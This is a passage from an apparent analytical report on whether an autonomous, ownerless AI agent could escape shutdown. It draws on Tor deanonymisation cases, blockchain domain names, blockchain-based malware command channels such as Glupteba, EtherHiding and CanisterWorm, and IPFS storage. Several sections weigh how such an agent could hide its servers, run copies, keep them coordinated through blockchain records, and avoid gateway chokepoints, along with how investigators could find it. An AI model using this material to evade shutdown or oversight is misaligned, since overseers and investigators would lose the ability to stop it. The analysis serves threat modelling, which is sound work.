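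Marques had encrypted the important parts of the disk, which delayed investigators by eight days. On July 30 they worked out the server's main password and obtained a readable copy from OVH. The encryption couldn't have kept the sites online if OVH had left the machine switched off.

How investigators first found the address remains secret. Kunzelman (2020), in *Man called largest child porn ‘facilitator’ by the FBI pleads guilty*, reports that the government kept its technique classified until shortly before the guilty plea, and even then gave the defence only "vague details". Nobody outside the investigation knows when the police first had a way to find the server, so Freedom Hosting's five years online are weak evidence of how long Tor itself can protect one.

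### Timing analysis in the Boystown case

Between 2019 and 2021, German federal police investigated Boystown, another abuse site, and traced one of its administrators, Andreas G., through Ricochet, a chat program that ran an onion service on each user's computer. The German broadcaster NDR, quoted in Security Affairs' *Tor Project commented on deanonymizing technique*, reported in 2024 that police had watched Tor relays and matched the timing of data packets passing through them. Watching more relays made it more likely that the target would use one of them. A journalist who uncovered the story told DW that the method takes so much monitoring that presumably only governments can use it.

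*Is Tor still safe to use?*, by Tor Project staff members isabela and pavel (2024), gives a more detailed reconstruction. They believe that police first made the target's onion service open circuits until one used a middle relay that police controlled, which revealed the guard next to it, and then used connection records to see which computers had been connected to that guard and when. Ricochet made this easier because the target's descriptor was available only while he was online, so police could compare those times with the connection records. The small number of people using the guard also made it easier.

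By then Tor had a defence against the first step, called vanguards. An onion service normally picks new middle relays often, so an attacker can make it open circuits repeatedly until it picks one of the attacker's relays. With vanguards, the service keeps its middle relays for a long time, which makes this attack much slower. Biryukov and colleagues recommended the same idea in 2013 and noted that earlier researchers had proposed it. A lighter version became part of Tor in version 0.4.7, and an updated version of Ricochet added it in June 2022. The old Ricochet had neither the lighter version nor the separate vanguards add-on.

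The Tor Project hadn't seen the documents behind the German reports, but members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had. After DW's reporting suggested that the attack also affected services using Tor's newer protocol, isabela and pavel said they couldn't confirm whether the affected service had vanguards, but thought it probably didn't. A user on the Tor forum, discussing *Is Tor still safe to use?*, objected that the police may have watched traffic at both ends of the connection. If that is right, vanguards would not have stopped them. The published evidence doesn't show which account is correct.

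Tor also began removing suspicious relays much more aggressively. Since the attacks, its staff have flagged thousands of relays, many of them run by a single operator or added in large groups, and the few trusted servers that maintain Tor's list of relays have voted to remove them. This would make the 2014 attack harder to repeat unnoticed, but police who get records from internet providers may not need relays of their own.

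### Which methods would work against an ownerless agent

In some of the best-known cases, personal details helped police find the operator, mostly after they had already found the machine. Marques had a home address and a bank card, and the person who ran Silk Road 2.0's server used an email address containing his own name, as JOLT Digest recounts. An ownerless agent has no home or past to trace, and nobody can arrest it to get its passwords, but police need only the machine to stop it.

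An agent might configure its server more carefully than Playpen's operator did, but it would also have more ways to reveal its IP address than a simple website that only answers requests. An agent browses the web, runs code and makes payments, and any program it uses to do so might connect to the internet without going through Tor. If strangers can give it tasks, an investigator could pose as a customer and ask it to open a file or visit a page set up to record its IP address. Whether this worked would depend on how strictly the machine forced all its traffic through Tor.

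The relay and timing attacks don't depend on who runs the service. Any customer can make the service open circuits, and an agent waiting for customers is always online. By contrast, isabela and pavel note that people who use Tor's browser for short sessions are less vulnerable to timing analysis. An agent that keeps the same address for years also gives investigators years to look for it. The $11,000 estimate from 2013 is probably too low now that Tor has changed its guards, but police forces have spent much more on single investigations.

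Once investigators have the IP address, they can go to the hosting company, as the FBI did with OVH. If the company's country has no treaty with theirs, or the company ignores requests, they may turn to its internet provider.

An agent could run several copies behind one onion address, since Tor lets operators spread a service over several machines. Suppose there are five copies, and investigators have a 50% chance of finding each one within a year, independently of the others. They would have a 97% chance of finding at least one copy and a 3% chance of finding all five. Running more copies would therefore make the service harder to shut down, but would also make investigators more likely to find at least one of its machines.

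Police who found one copy could find the rest if it contained payment records or the addresses of the other machines. It might also contain the private key to the onion address, which would let police run their own service there. Tor lets a human operator keep the main key offline, but an ownerless agent has no one to do that and would have to leave the key on a machine it could reach. The chances of finding each copy would also no longer be independent if the same company hosted several of them, as happened with the 129 services seized in Bulgaria.

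However, copies would make it harder to confirm that a suspected machine was the right one. A commenter on the Tor Project's Onymous post suggested briefly unplugging suspected servers to see which onion service disappeared. The FBI saw this happen when OVH took Marques's server offline. The test would not work if other copies kept answering at the same address.

Constant heavy computation would probably be more obvious to the hosting company than to anyone watching the network. A model that writes 100 words each second sends only about 600 bytes of text in that time, far less than a video stream. The company would see graphics processors running at full power day and night, but many of its lawful customers would use them the same way.

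Heat may also help locate an onion service, because a computer's clock runs slightly faster or slower as its processor warms up. In an attack described by Biryukov and colleagues, an investigator sends the service many requests to make its processor work harder, while checking the clocks of suspected servers for a matching change. The investigator needs a list of suspected servers and has to check each one, so the method is impractical for an ordinary website that could be on any of millions of machines.

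For an agent running a very large model, the list might be much shorter, because relatively few machines have enough graphics processors. But if the agent were constantly busy, extra requests would hardly change the temperature. The method would also measure the clock of the machine that answers on Tor, which might not be the one running the model. An agent could put its onion service on a small, cheap server and rent graphics processors elsewhere, but it would then depend on two hosts.

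## Blockchain domain names since 2011: who has to resolve them

Nobody can cancel an onion address, but current addresses are 56 characters long and hard to remember. In 2001, the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn proposed that a naming system could have only two of three properties: memorable names, protection against false answers, and no central authority. Onion addresses lack the first, while the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into servers' numerical addresses, depends on a central authority. Since 2011, several projects have tried to get all three properties by keeping the list of names on a blockchain.

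### Who can suspend an ordinary domain

Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell ordinary domains to customers. Registries sit behind them, and each runs the database for one or more endings, as Verisign does for .com. The root sits above the registries. It is a short list that computers use to find which registry handles which ending, and ICANN, a nonprofit organization, coordinates it.

A draft *Report of the Technical Study Group* (2026) for ICANN explains that registrars and registries can each take a name out of the DNS by placing a hold on it. The website's server keeps running, but browsers can no longer find it by name. Removing an ending from the root would disable all the names under that ending.

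In 2026, a Texas judge ordered Verisign, the .com registry, to lock the domain of a pornography site that didn't check its visitors' ages. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain* (2026), the lock would last until the site's parent company introduced checks and paid a $9.14 million bond. The company had ignored the lawsuit and a default judgment, but the court didn't need its cooperation because Verisign could suspend the name. A foreign registrar would not have helped, since the site would have needed a top-level domain run by a company outside US jurisdiction, as Conrad (2026) pointed out in *New DNS vulnerability*, a discussion among network operators. An ownerless agent with a .com address could lose it the same way, even if nobody responded to the court.

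### Namecoin and its 28 websites

Namecoin, which started in April 2011, is a modified version of Bitcoin that records names as well as payments. Its domains end in .bit. *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, by Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, describes how registration works. A user first publishes only a hash of the name, so that nobody watching can see the name and claim it. After at least 12 more blocks, or about two hours, the user publishes the name itself with a value, such as a server's address. After that, only someone with the owner's private key can change the value.

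Namecoin has no registrar or registry that could receive a court order, and its nodes can't enforce rules that aren't in the software, such as trademark law. But a name expires if its owner doesn't renew it within 36,000 blocks, or about 250 days. If an agent stopped running for a year, anyone could claim its name, including police who wanted to see who still used it.

In 2015, Kalodner and colleagues found that only 9,354 of 119,624 .bit domains had records meant to direct visitors somewhere. When the researchers requested the front page of each, 5,374 responded, but 4,629 of those belonged to three squatters, who had registered names to resell them. After removing duplicates, error pages and nearly empty pages, the researchers had 222 left. All but 28 were also available at an ordinary domain.

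The researchers checked only front pages over unencrypted web connections. They thought they had missed very few real websites, but their method could not have detected programs that used .bit names for something other than web pages, such as two copies of an agent looking each other up.

Part of the problem was that .bit isn't in the DNS root, so an ordinary computer can't look up a .bit name. The most secure solution was to install software that kept its own copy of the blockchain. People could also change their settings to use a DNS server that answered for .bit, or go through a website that did the lookup for them, but then they had to trust whoever ran the server or website. APNIC's *DNS evolution* (2022) notes that most users are very reluctant to change such settings.

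### Why OpenNIC dropped .bit

OpenNIC, which runs an alternative to the DNS root, was one of the services that resolved .bit names. This was convenient for criminals, who could buy a name for about 2.4 cents, according to abuse.ch's *.bit - the next generation of bulletproof hosting*. Companies and internet providers often filter out harmful domains on their own DNS servers, but Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, points out that .bit lookups go to other servers and so avoid those filters.

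In June 2019, OpenNIC's members voted 13 to two to stop supporting .bit. In its notice for the vote, OpenNIC (2019) complained that criminals were using the domains as malware hubs and that nobody could contact the owners. Members also worried about trouble with the police if child abuse sites moved to .bit, according to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias.

The names stayed on the blockchain and their owners still controlled them, but anyone who relied on OpenNIC to look them up had to find another way. Namecoin's developers, who had criticized OpenNIC for supporting .bit through a central service, were pleased. Namecoin's *OpenNIC does the right thing* (2019) predicted that many of the affected users would switch to decentralized methods.

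### Looking up an Ethereum name

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) stores names ending in .eth in a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. A name can point to a payment address or to a file on IPFS, a network whose users store and share files.

Most people seem to use ENS for payments. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021), a study of 465,827 registered names, found that 39.3% were active and that 67.3% of record settings were blockchain addresses. It also found some malicious websites, some scam addresses, and a few squatters holding many famous brand names. ENS now claims more than 1.6 million names, according to Domain Incite. ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach* (2026) mentions 2 million decentralized "sites" under .eth, but if people still use ENS as they did in 2021, many of those are probably wallet names.

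Browsers such as Chrome can't look up .eth names, so their users usually go through a gateway, an ordinary web server that does it for them. One popular gateway is eth.limo. Anyone who wants to see the website at example.eth can type example.eth.limo, which is a normal DNS name. Urbelis (2026), in *VZW Blocking Error*, describes how the gateway then finds the site. Several parties along the way could refuse:

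| What happens | Who could refuse |
|---|---|
| A phone asks a DNS server for the address of example.eth.limo | The phone company, which usually runs that server |
| The DNS server follows the chain from the root to .limo to eth.limo | The .limo registry, or the registrar that manages eth.limo |
| The phone connects to the gateway and requests the page | The gateway's operators, or their hosting company |
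| The gateway reads the record for example.eth from Ethereum | Whoever runs the Ethereum node that it uses |
| The gateway uses the fingerprint in the record to fetch the file from IPFS | The people who store the file, if all of them refuse |
| The browser displays the page | The browser's maker, if it blocks the site as dangerous |

None of these parties can change the record itself. In principle, only the holder of the private key can remove an ENS name. But the *SSAC Report on the Evolution of Internet Name Resolution* (2023), by ICANN's security committee, found that seven people controlled the contract behind ENS and .eth, and that any four of them could change it. A court that could compel four of them might have been able to get a name removed at that time.

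### How eth.link and eth.limo went offline

ENS Labs, the company behind ENS, had run an earlier gateway at eth.link since 2017. Virgil Griffith owned the domain, and only he could renew it. In 2022, he was serving a five-year prison sentence for speaking at a conference in North Korea about using cryptocurrency to evade sanctions.

GoDaddy, the registrar, announced that eth.link's registration had expired in July 2022. ENS Labs and Griffith said it was valid until July 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Restored After Ethereum Name Service Wins Injunction Against GoDaddy* (2022). The domain sold at auction for $852,000, according to Domain Name Wire, and the winning bidder, Manifold Finance, said it planned to run the gateway itself. ENS Labs and Griffith sued, accusing GoDaddy of breaking its contract. A federal judge ordered the return of the domain, and it came back online on September 19.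 Domain Name Wire thought that "no one played dirty" and that GoDaddy had followed the normal process for an expired domain.

The case continued long after the gateway was back. arachnid told the members of ENS's governing organization in *Determine ENS Labs' next steps in eth.link litigation* that ENS Labs had already spent about $750,000. The members approved a $300,000 settlement that let the company keep the domain. In total, ENS spent about a million dollars to keep one ordinary domain, though the .eth names themselves were safe on Ethereum throughout. An ownerless agent that lost a domain this way would have nobody to go to court for it.

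eth.limo has also had trouble. On January 31, 2026, users began reporting that Verizon's mobile network could not find any of the sites under eth.limo. Mark Jeftovic (2026), in *Verizon resolvers blackholing ENS bridge domain*, tested one of Verizon's DNS servers, which answered that the name he had requested did not exist. The same sites still worked over Wi-Fi. Urbelis, the general counsel of ENS Labs, suspected that Verizon had blocked the whole domain by mistake, without realizing how many separate websites depended on it.

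In April 2026, someone hijacked the gateway's domain by impersonating a member of the eth.limo team to get into its account at EasyDNS, the registrar. According to eth.limo (2026), the attacker pointed the domain to other name servers at 2:23 a.m. on April 18, and EasyDNS reversed the change about five and a half hours later. In between, the attacker could have sent visitors to a fake site.

DNSSEC, a security system that adds signatures to DNS answers, helped prevent this. The attacker didn't have eth.limo's signing keys, so DNS servers that checked the signatures returned an error instead of the attacker's answer. People using those servers couldn't reach the sites, but they weren't sent to fake ones, and eth.limo knew of no harm to users. This was partly luck. *Hijacking of eth.limo* (Bortzmeyer, 2026) notes that the attacker could also have changed the record that identifies the correct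 signing key, but forgot to.

CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* describes a wave of hijackings against other cryptocurrency sites. The attackers sent visitors to pages designed to empty their wallets. The affected operators said the attackers had got in at the registrar level.

### Browser support and the price of joining the DNS

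A browser that resolves blockchain names itself doesn't need a gateway. In 2022, Opera could open ENS names, Brave those from Unstoppable Domains, and Beacon, a smaller browser, those from Handshake. In *OCTO-34 Challenges with Alternative Name Systems*, Chew (2022) thought that ICANN's technical staff regarded these browsers as marginal and would change their view once Chrome, Firefox and Edge also supported such names. ICANN's draft from August 2026 still describes alternative naming systems as lacking the DNS's global reach.

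These systems also differ in who can refuse to register a name. Unstoppable Domains, a California company, sells names with endings such as .crypto and .wallet. Customers have to register through its website, according to ICANN SSAC, so the company can turn a buyer away. Handshake auctions whole endings, and the winner can act as a registry. *Blockchain-Based Decentralized Domain Name System* (2025), which proposes a competing design, criticizes Handshake for focusing on who owns these endings rather than on making names work in practice, and argues that the auctions discourage new users.

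Blockchain names would work in every browser if they were also part of the DNS. This isn't possible for .eth, because ICANN's rules reserve ETH as the three-letter country code for Ethiopia. But some registries want to offer names that work in both systems, and ICANN's draft sets conditions for them. If such a name is deactivated in one system because of abuse or a court order, the registry must disable it in all of them. A blockchain name added to the DNS on these terms would therefore be about as easy to suspend as a .com domain.

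### Names that only software has to read

An agent can use .eth or .bit names even if no popular browser supports them. ICANN SSAC notes that programs using alternative naming systems often include their own software for looking up names, which often bypasses the computer's DNS settings. An agent could do the same and read records straight from the blockchain, as some malware does. Of the parties in the table, it would then depend only on whoever ran the blockchain node it used, and it could run that node itself. It wouldn't need IPFS, because a record can contain a server's address instead of a file's fingerprint.

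A blockchain domain name could help an agent's copies find each other. A copy that moved to a new host could publish its new address under the agent's name, and the others could look it up. The name could also point to an onion service, as nine .bit names did in 2015. If police seized the onion service's private key, the agent could create another onion service and change the record to point to it.

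But the key to the blockchain name poses the same problem as the key to an onion service, since police who seize a machine that holds it can redirect the other copies. If only one copy holds the key and its machine is lost, the record can no longer be changed, and ENS has no support staff who could restore access.

Blockchain records are also public, so investigators who learned the agent's name could look up its current address as easily as its copies could. They could also see where the agent had been, because old records stay on the blockchain. A name's owner can avoid this by pointing the name to a separate name server that gives out the current address, as about a third of the .bit names with working records did in 2015. However, the agent would then depend on that server and whoever hosted it.

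An agent's customers are harder for it to reach than its own copies. Other agents could find its service by reading the blockchain, but a person using Chrome would still need a gateway or an ordinary domain. If a gateway blocked its page, an agent that sold its work mainly to people through its own website could therefore lose most of its income, even while it kept in touch with all its copies.

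## Public blockchains as command channels for malware, from the 2010s to 2026

Some criminals already use blockchains to stay in touch with the computers in their botnets, much as an agent's copies might use a blockchain name to find each other. Most botnets take orders from a command server, and the infected computers have to know its address. If the address never changes, a hosting company or the police can disable the whole botnet by taking that server offline. Glupteba, a Russian botnet, avoided this by having its infected computers look for the current address in transactions from particular Bitcoin accounts (Paganini, 2022, *Google won a lawsuit against the Glupteba botnet operators*).

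Bitcoin lets a sender attach a short message to a payment, up to 80 bytes in 2022 according to the security company Nozomi Networks (2022). Nobody can delete the message once the payment is in the ledger. If the operators lose a server, they rent another and attach its address to a new payment. The infected computers find the address the next time they check. Police can't redirect the computers by posting a false address, because only the holder of the private key can make payments from the operators' account. Cerber, an earlier ransomware program (malware that locks files until the victim pays), also took its servers' names from Bitcoin payments.

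The blockchain protects only the message. A botnet also needs a working server, a supply of infected computers and a way to read the ledger, and defenders have targeted all three.

### Glupteba before and after Google's lawsuit

Glupteba appeared in 2014 and had infected an estimated one million Windows devices by 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google disrupts Russian botnet, files lawsuit against the operators* (2021). It stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and passed other people's internet traffic through its victims' connections. Nozomi Networks traced its Bitcoin messages back to June 2019. Infected computers checked these messages only as a backup, when the main servers stopped responding.

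Google moved against the botnet in December 2021, after a year of preparation. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* reports that during that year the company removed about 63 million Google Docs that had spread the malware and closed 1,183 Google accounts and 908 cloud projects. In the final days of that work, hosting companies and the network company Cloudflare helped it take down the command servers. Google also sued two men it believed were running the botnet from Russia, and warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through Bitcoin.

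Nozomi Networks later searched the entire Bitcoin ledger for Glupteba's messages. It found that the operators had kept posting until December 29, about three weeks after Google's announcement, then stopped until the start of June 2022. The new campaign used more Bitcoin addresses than any earlier one and ten times as many onion services as the 2021 campaign. Nozomi Networks thought the operators had needed about six months to build it from scratch.

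This suggests that the backup worked less well than it was designed to. If the surviving computers had needed only a new server address, a single payment in December could have supplied it. The ledger doesn't show what went wrong. There may have been too few infected computers left to be worth reconnecting, since Google had cut off some of the downloads that brought in new victims.

Accounts differ on how fully Glupteba recovered. Nozomi Networks thought the new campaign was much larger than the old one, while Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported 78% fewer infected computers over the year. Both could be right, because Nozomi Networks was counting Bitcoin addresses and servers. The number of infected computers is the better measure of harm, although the 78% figure comes from Google, which brought the lawsuit.

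In September 2022, during the lawsuit, the defendants' lawyer offered Google the private keys to Glupteba's Bitcoin addresses, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). In return, he asked for $1 million for each of the two defendants, $110,000 in legal fees and a promise that Google would not report them to the police. The defendants said the keys would help Google shut the botnet down. This is plausible, because anyone with the keys could post the address of a harmless server for the infected computers to contact. Google called the offer extortionate and reported it to the police. The judge ruled for Google and ordered the defendants and their lawyer to pay its legal fees.

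### EtherHiding and the servers that read the blockchain

In September 2023, criminals began storing parts of their malware in smart contracts on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. This technique is known as EtherHiding. Nobody can alter a contract's code after its creator publishes it, but the code can let the creator change the data the contract stores, so the criminals can replace a server address or a piece of malware at any time.

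*New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that broke into websites and added a short script to their pages. When someone visited one of these pages, the script fetched instructions from the blockchain and displayed a fake message, such as a notice that the visitor's browser needed an update. Visitors who followed the message installed software that stole their passwords. In June 2025, Google's researchers counted about 14,000 web pages with the script.

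North Korean hackers adopted the technique in February 2025, the first time Google had seen a government's hackers use it. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that the hackers posed as recruiters and gave software developers a coding test that contained malware. The malware fetched its later stages from BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum.

Both groups could change their instructions cheaply. The criminal group paid between $0.25 and $1.50 for each update, and its main wallet started with about $66, enough for 44 to 264 updates. The North Korean group updated one contract more than 20 times in four months at an average of $1.37, or roughly $30 in total, which is less than almost any takedown would cost the defenders.

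However, neither group read the blockchain directly. A victim's computer doesn't keep a copy of the ledger, so the malware had to query a third party that did. The criminal group used an RPC endpoint, a server through which software can read from or write to a blockchain without running its own node. The North Koreans used companies that offer searchable copies of the ledger. These companies can see the requests and refuse them. When Google contacted the companies the North Koreans were using, some acted quickly and others never responded.

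The malware queried several of these companies at once, probably so that it would still work if one refused. Victims are therefore protected only if all the companies refuse. An employer can block every known service of this kind on its own network, as Nozomi Networks recommends, but this doesn't protect people on other networks.

Malware could avoid these companies by running a full blockchain node. Kojusner and colleagues saw neither group try this, and they point out that a node needs a lot of storage and computing power, takes a long time to set up and is easy to trace. Most of these drawbacks would matter less to an agent that rented its own server, because it wouldn't be hiding on someone else's computer, and a machine large enough for a model with trillions of weights would also have room for a node. RPC endpoints are therefore probably a weaker chokepoint for a large agent than for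 malware.

### What defenders learn from the same ledger

As with blockchain names, investigators can look up a new server address as easily as the infected computers can, and then ask the hosting company to shut the server down. Glupteba's messages were encrypted, but Nozomi Networks could decrypt them because the malware contained the key, which the infected computers needed to read them. After a shutdown, the operators need another server before they can post a new address, which takes minutes and costs about a dollar.

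An agent's copies would have the same weakness. If they encrypted their messages to each other, every copy would need the key, so police who seized one machine might be able to follow the others until the agent changed keys.

The ledger also preserves payment history. Magee and colleagues found that the main wallets behind the criminal group's two sets of contracts had received money from the same intermediary wallet, associated with the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. They warn that a shared wallet at a busy exchange is weak evidence on its own, but the two sets of contracts had also started out with identical code. Nozomi Networks believes that at least five exchanges and merchants had funded Glupteba's addresses since 2019. An exchange that checks its customers' identities may be able to name the person behind such a payment. If an agent earned its own cryptocurrency, it could pay for its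 messages without going through an exchange, and investigators would have to start from the agent's customers.

Investigators can see when the operators posted a message, but the ledger doesn't record reads, so it can't show how many infected computers fetched the message or where they are. Whoever runs the RPC endpoint those computers used may know.

Defenders can also label a contract as dangerous. BscScan, a website for browsing BNB Smart Chain, displayed a warning on one of the malicious contracts. The warning might help a person who looked the contract up, but it did not affect malware that read the contract automatically.

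The criminal group last updated its contracts on July 23, 2025. Magee and colleagues suspect that the group paused its activity or changed its methods, and they don't attribute this to any action by defenders.

### How somebody blocked CanisterWorm

In March 2026, criminals tried using the Internet Computer, a blockchain that can also serve web pages, as a command channel. It runs programs called canisters, which anyone can open in a normal browser. Wiz's *Trivy Compromised* (2026) reports that a group calling itself TeamPCP inserted password-stealing code into Trivy, a tool that companies use to check software for security flaws. The group then used stolen accounts to spread a worm through npm, a public library of code packages. ThaiCERT's *New “CanisterWorm” Malware Targets Kubernetes via npm* reports more than 45 infected packages.

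The CanisterWorm malware regularly checked a canister on the Internet Computer for a link to its next program. Researchers had never seen malware use the network this way, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. At times the canister linked only to a Rick Astley video. On the weekend of March 21, it began offering a program designed to erase data on computers set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that there was no reliable way to tell whether the program had destroyed anything.

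ThaiCERT warned that the decentralized design made a takedown much harder. By 21:31 UTC on March 22, Wiz had found the canister replaced by a notice, "Unavailable Due to Policy Violation", about eight hours after reporting that it was offering the harmful program. But KrebsOnSecurity wrote the next day that canisters stay reachable for as long as their operators pay the fees.

Wiz doesn't say who blocked the canister, but it was almost certainly DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer. The malware reached the canister through a web address ending in raw.icp0.io, and DFINITY's *raw.icp0.o and icp0.io listed in Spamhaus DBL* describes that domain as the foundation's own. DFINITY's *CODE OF CONDUCT icp0.io (ic0.app) BOUNDARY NODES* lets the gateway's operator stop serving any canister at its "sole discretion". Anyone who then tries to open the canister sees a notice that it broke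 the rules.

The canister stayed on the blockchain because the block applied only to the gateway. Other people can run gateways with their own rules, as the Internet Computer Wiki's *Content Filtering via Boundary Nodes* explains, and software made for the network can bypass DFINITY's filter. But TeamPCP had written a single web address into its malware, so it would have needed another way to reach the installed copies before it could send them to a different gateway.

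DFINITY's filter grew out of a dispute in February 2022, when Nintendo demanded the removal of a canister that let people play Super Mario 64. The network's governing body could in principle have voted to remove canisters, but its members preferred to let each gateway's operator decide what to serve under local law.

The operator of a popular gateway also has its own reasons to refuse. Spamhaus once put DFINITY's two main domains on a blocklist, and DFINITY warned that some internet filters might block them as a result. This could have affected every canister that people reached through those domains, including lawful ones. A company that wants to keep its domains off such lists will probably remove an agent that attracts complaints, even without a court order.

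An agent could appeal, but DFINITY asks for a full name and contact information. DFINITY also doesn't notify anyone when it blocks a canister, because it has no way to identify and contact whoever controls it. An ownerless agent would learn of the block only when it or one of its customers tried to open the page.

According to Tom's Hardware's *CanisterWorm malware wipes Iranian machines for no apparent reason*, participants in the Internet Computer have to go through identity checks, so the network is less permissionless than Bitcoin in this way too. If DFINITY's filter were not enough, a court could identify those participants and approach them next.

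Blocking the canister didn't stop other criminals from using the Internet Computer. Anti-Abuse reports that a later campaign, CanisterSprawl, sent stolen data to a canister on the network, among other destinations.

### Whether the blockchain itself can refuse

In all these cases, defenders worked around the blockchain. The people who run a blockchain can also intervene directly, as Ethereum's users did when they reversed the DAO theft in 2016. Hu and Fangting point out that stopping the DAO contract took a contested hard fork, which split the whole network.

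The theft took place in June and the fork in July, about five weeks later. Users had that long to respond because the DAO's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money immediately. Malware, by contrast, acts on a message within minutes.

Ethereum's users also had a financial reason to act, because many had put money into the DAO. Glupteba's victims were mostly owners of Windows computers, and Bitcoin's users would have gained very little from rewriting their ledger to help them. Bitcoin's users would have even less reason to intervene against an agent that sent its copies an occasional message, though an agent that stole large sums from a blockchain's users might provoke a fork.

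Block publishers could also refuse to include an agent's transactions, for example because a government had sanctioned its address. If publishers with 90% of Bitcoin's computing power refused, the other 10% would still publish about one block in ten. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a message would wait about 100 minutes on average. If 99% refused, the wait would be about 17 hours. An agent with only one machine left might not be able to wait that long, but one with copies in several places probably could.

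To keep the message out completely, a majority would also have to reject any block that contained it, discarding other publishers' valid work and the unrelated payments in those blocks. This would be much more drastic than quietly leaving a transaction out, and the publishers whose blocks were rejected would lose money.

Filtering affects only new messages. Anyone with a copy of the blockchain can still read the old ones, so an agent's copies could keep using the last address it posted. The publishers also have to know which accounts to filter. Glupteba used one Bitcoin address in 2019, four in 2021 and many more in 2022.

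### What fits on a blockchain

An onion address fits easily into an 80-byte Bitcoin message, but a large model doesn't. At 80 bytes per message, storing the 1.4 terabytes of *Kimi K3*'s weights would take

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{12}}{80}=1.75\times10^{10}$$

or 17.5 billion payments. Longer messages would reduce the number of payments, but Bitcoin can add only about four megabytes of data every ten minutes. Even if nobody else made a payment, the model would fill every block for nearly seven years.

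Storing the weights would not be enough to run the model, which is far too large for a smart contract to execute. A contract could keep a short list of which copies were running and what each was working on, but the copies would have to run on processors they had rented or broken into.

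## IPFS, Filecoin and Arweave since 2015: how content is removed

A model large enough to fill every new Bitcoin block for years fits on one ordinary hard disk, and several networks let people share or rent disk space. The programmer Juan Benet proposed the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) in 2014, and the first version appeared in 2015. According to *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025), the aim was a file system that anyone could use without permission and nobody could censor. Protocol Labs, the company behind IPFS, later developed Filecoin, where customers pay other people to store their files. Arweave, a separate network, started in June 2018.

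A file stays on IPFS as long as somebody chooses to keep a copy. On Filecoin, a provider keeps it under a paid contract, and on Arweave, most of a one-time payment goes into a fund meant to cover storage indefinitely. These differences determine who can remove a file.

### How a file gets onto IPFS and back

Suppose an agent stores a backup of its memory on IPFS. The IPFS program on its machine splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes until a single hash, called the content identifier (CID), covers the whole file. People request the file by its CID instead of its location, which is called content addressing. Changing one character of the file would produce a different CID, so a downloader can check that nobody has altered the file.

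The IPFS program leaves the file on the agent's machine and only announces where it is, whereas Freenet sends the file to strangers. Every IPFS node has an ID, a number in the same range as the CIDs. The program finds the 20 nodes whose IDs are closest to the file's CID and gives each a provider record, a short note with the CID and the machine's address. These 20 nodes are the file's resolvers. They discard the record after 48 hours at most, so the agent's machine has to keep renewing it.

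A downloader first queries the few hundred nodes it is connected to. If none of them has the file, it queries the nodes it knows with IDs near the CID. These return nodes with closer IDs, which it queries in turn until it reaches the resolvers. The resolvers return the provider's address, and the downloader gets the file directly from the provider. By default, the downloader's own program then makes the file available to others for 12 to 48 hours, depending on the version.

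A popular file therefore gains copies without any effort from its publisher. An agent's private backup wouldn't, as on Freenet, so somebody would have to pin it, which means telling a node to keep it permanently. Companies called pinning services do this for customers, and they can delete their copies whenever they want. IPFSHost's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for example, bans phishing kits, malware and unauthorized copies of copyrighted works. Such a company may find it hard to identify a customer. Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues (2025), in *Hello, won’t you tell me your name?*, examined how people can spread harmful content on IPFS anonymously, including through pinning services and gateways.

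Anyone who knows a CID can look up the machines that offer the file, which makes hosts easier to identify than on Freenet. But the records are often incomplete. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (*Guardians of the Galaxy*, 2024) looked up 10,668 nodes that had offered files from a public denylist and could place only about 30% of them in a country. About half gave an address that works only inside a private network, and another fifth gave no address that the researchers could find.

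### How much of IPFS is in commercial clouds

*The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) describes 101 crawls of IPFS in spring 2023. Each crawl collected the contacts of known nodes, then the contacts of those contacts, and so on. On average, a crawl found about 25,800 nodes. Commercial data centres hosted 79.6% of them, and three cloud companies hosted 51.9%.

A year earlier, *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) had put the cloud share below 2.3%. Balduf and colleagues explain that the earlier study counted every IP address it saw over many crawls. Home internet connections often change address, so this method could count one home computer many times but a cloud server only once. Applying it to their own data lowered the cloud share to 39.9%. They attribute the rest of the gap to the number of crawls, because each added crawl brings in new home addresses. For their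 own estimate, they counted each node once per crawl and averaged the results, which better reflects the network at any one time.

The 79.6% figure leaves out many home computers because it covers only nodes that accept connections from the internet. A computer behind a home router can offer files through a relay, and about 36% of the nodes offering files did so. Around 80% of these used a cloud-hosted relay.

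The location of the files matters more for removal. Balduf and colleagues checked who offered 5.6 million CIDs that users had requested over 28 days. Nearly 95% were offered by at least one cloud machine, but only 23% were available exclusively from clouds. If all the cloud companies had banned IPFS, about 77% of this content would still have had a copy outside the cloud, but it would have been much harder to find because most resolvers and relays would have gone too.

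The network would probably survive heavy losses. In a simulation based on one crawl, removing 90% of the nodes at random left 96% of the rest connected to each other. Removing the best-connected nodes first did more damage, but the network broke up completely only after about 60% of all nodes were gone. A single file is much easier to attack. *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* found that a file's hosts are often few and concentrated in a small number of networks. Someone who controls a user's connection can cut the user off from a file by blocking those hosts and any nearby nodes with a temporary copy.

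### What gateways and the Bad Bits list remove

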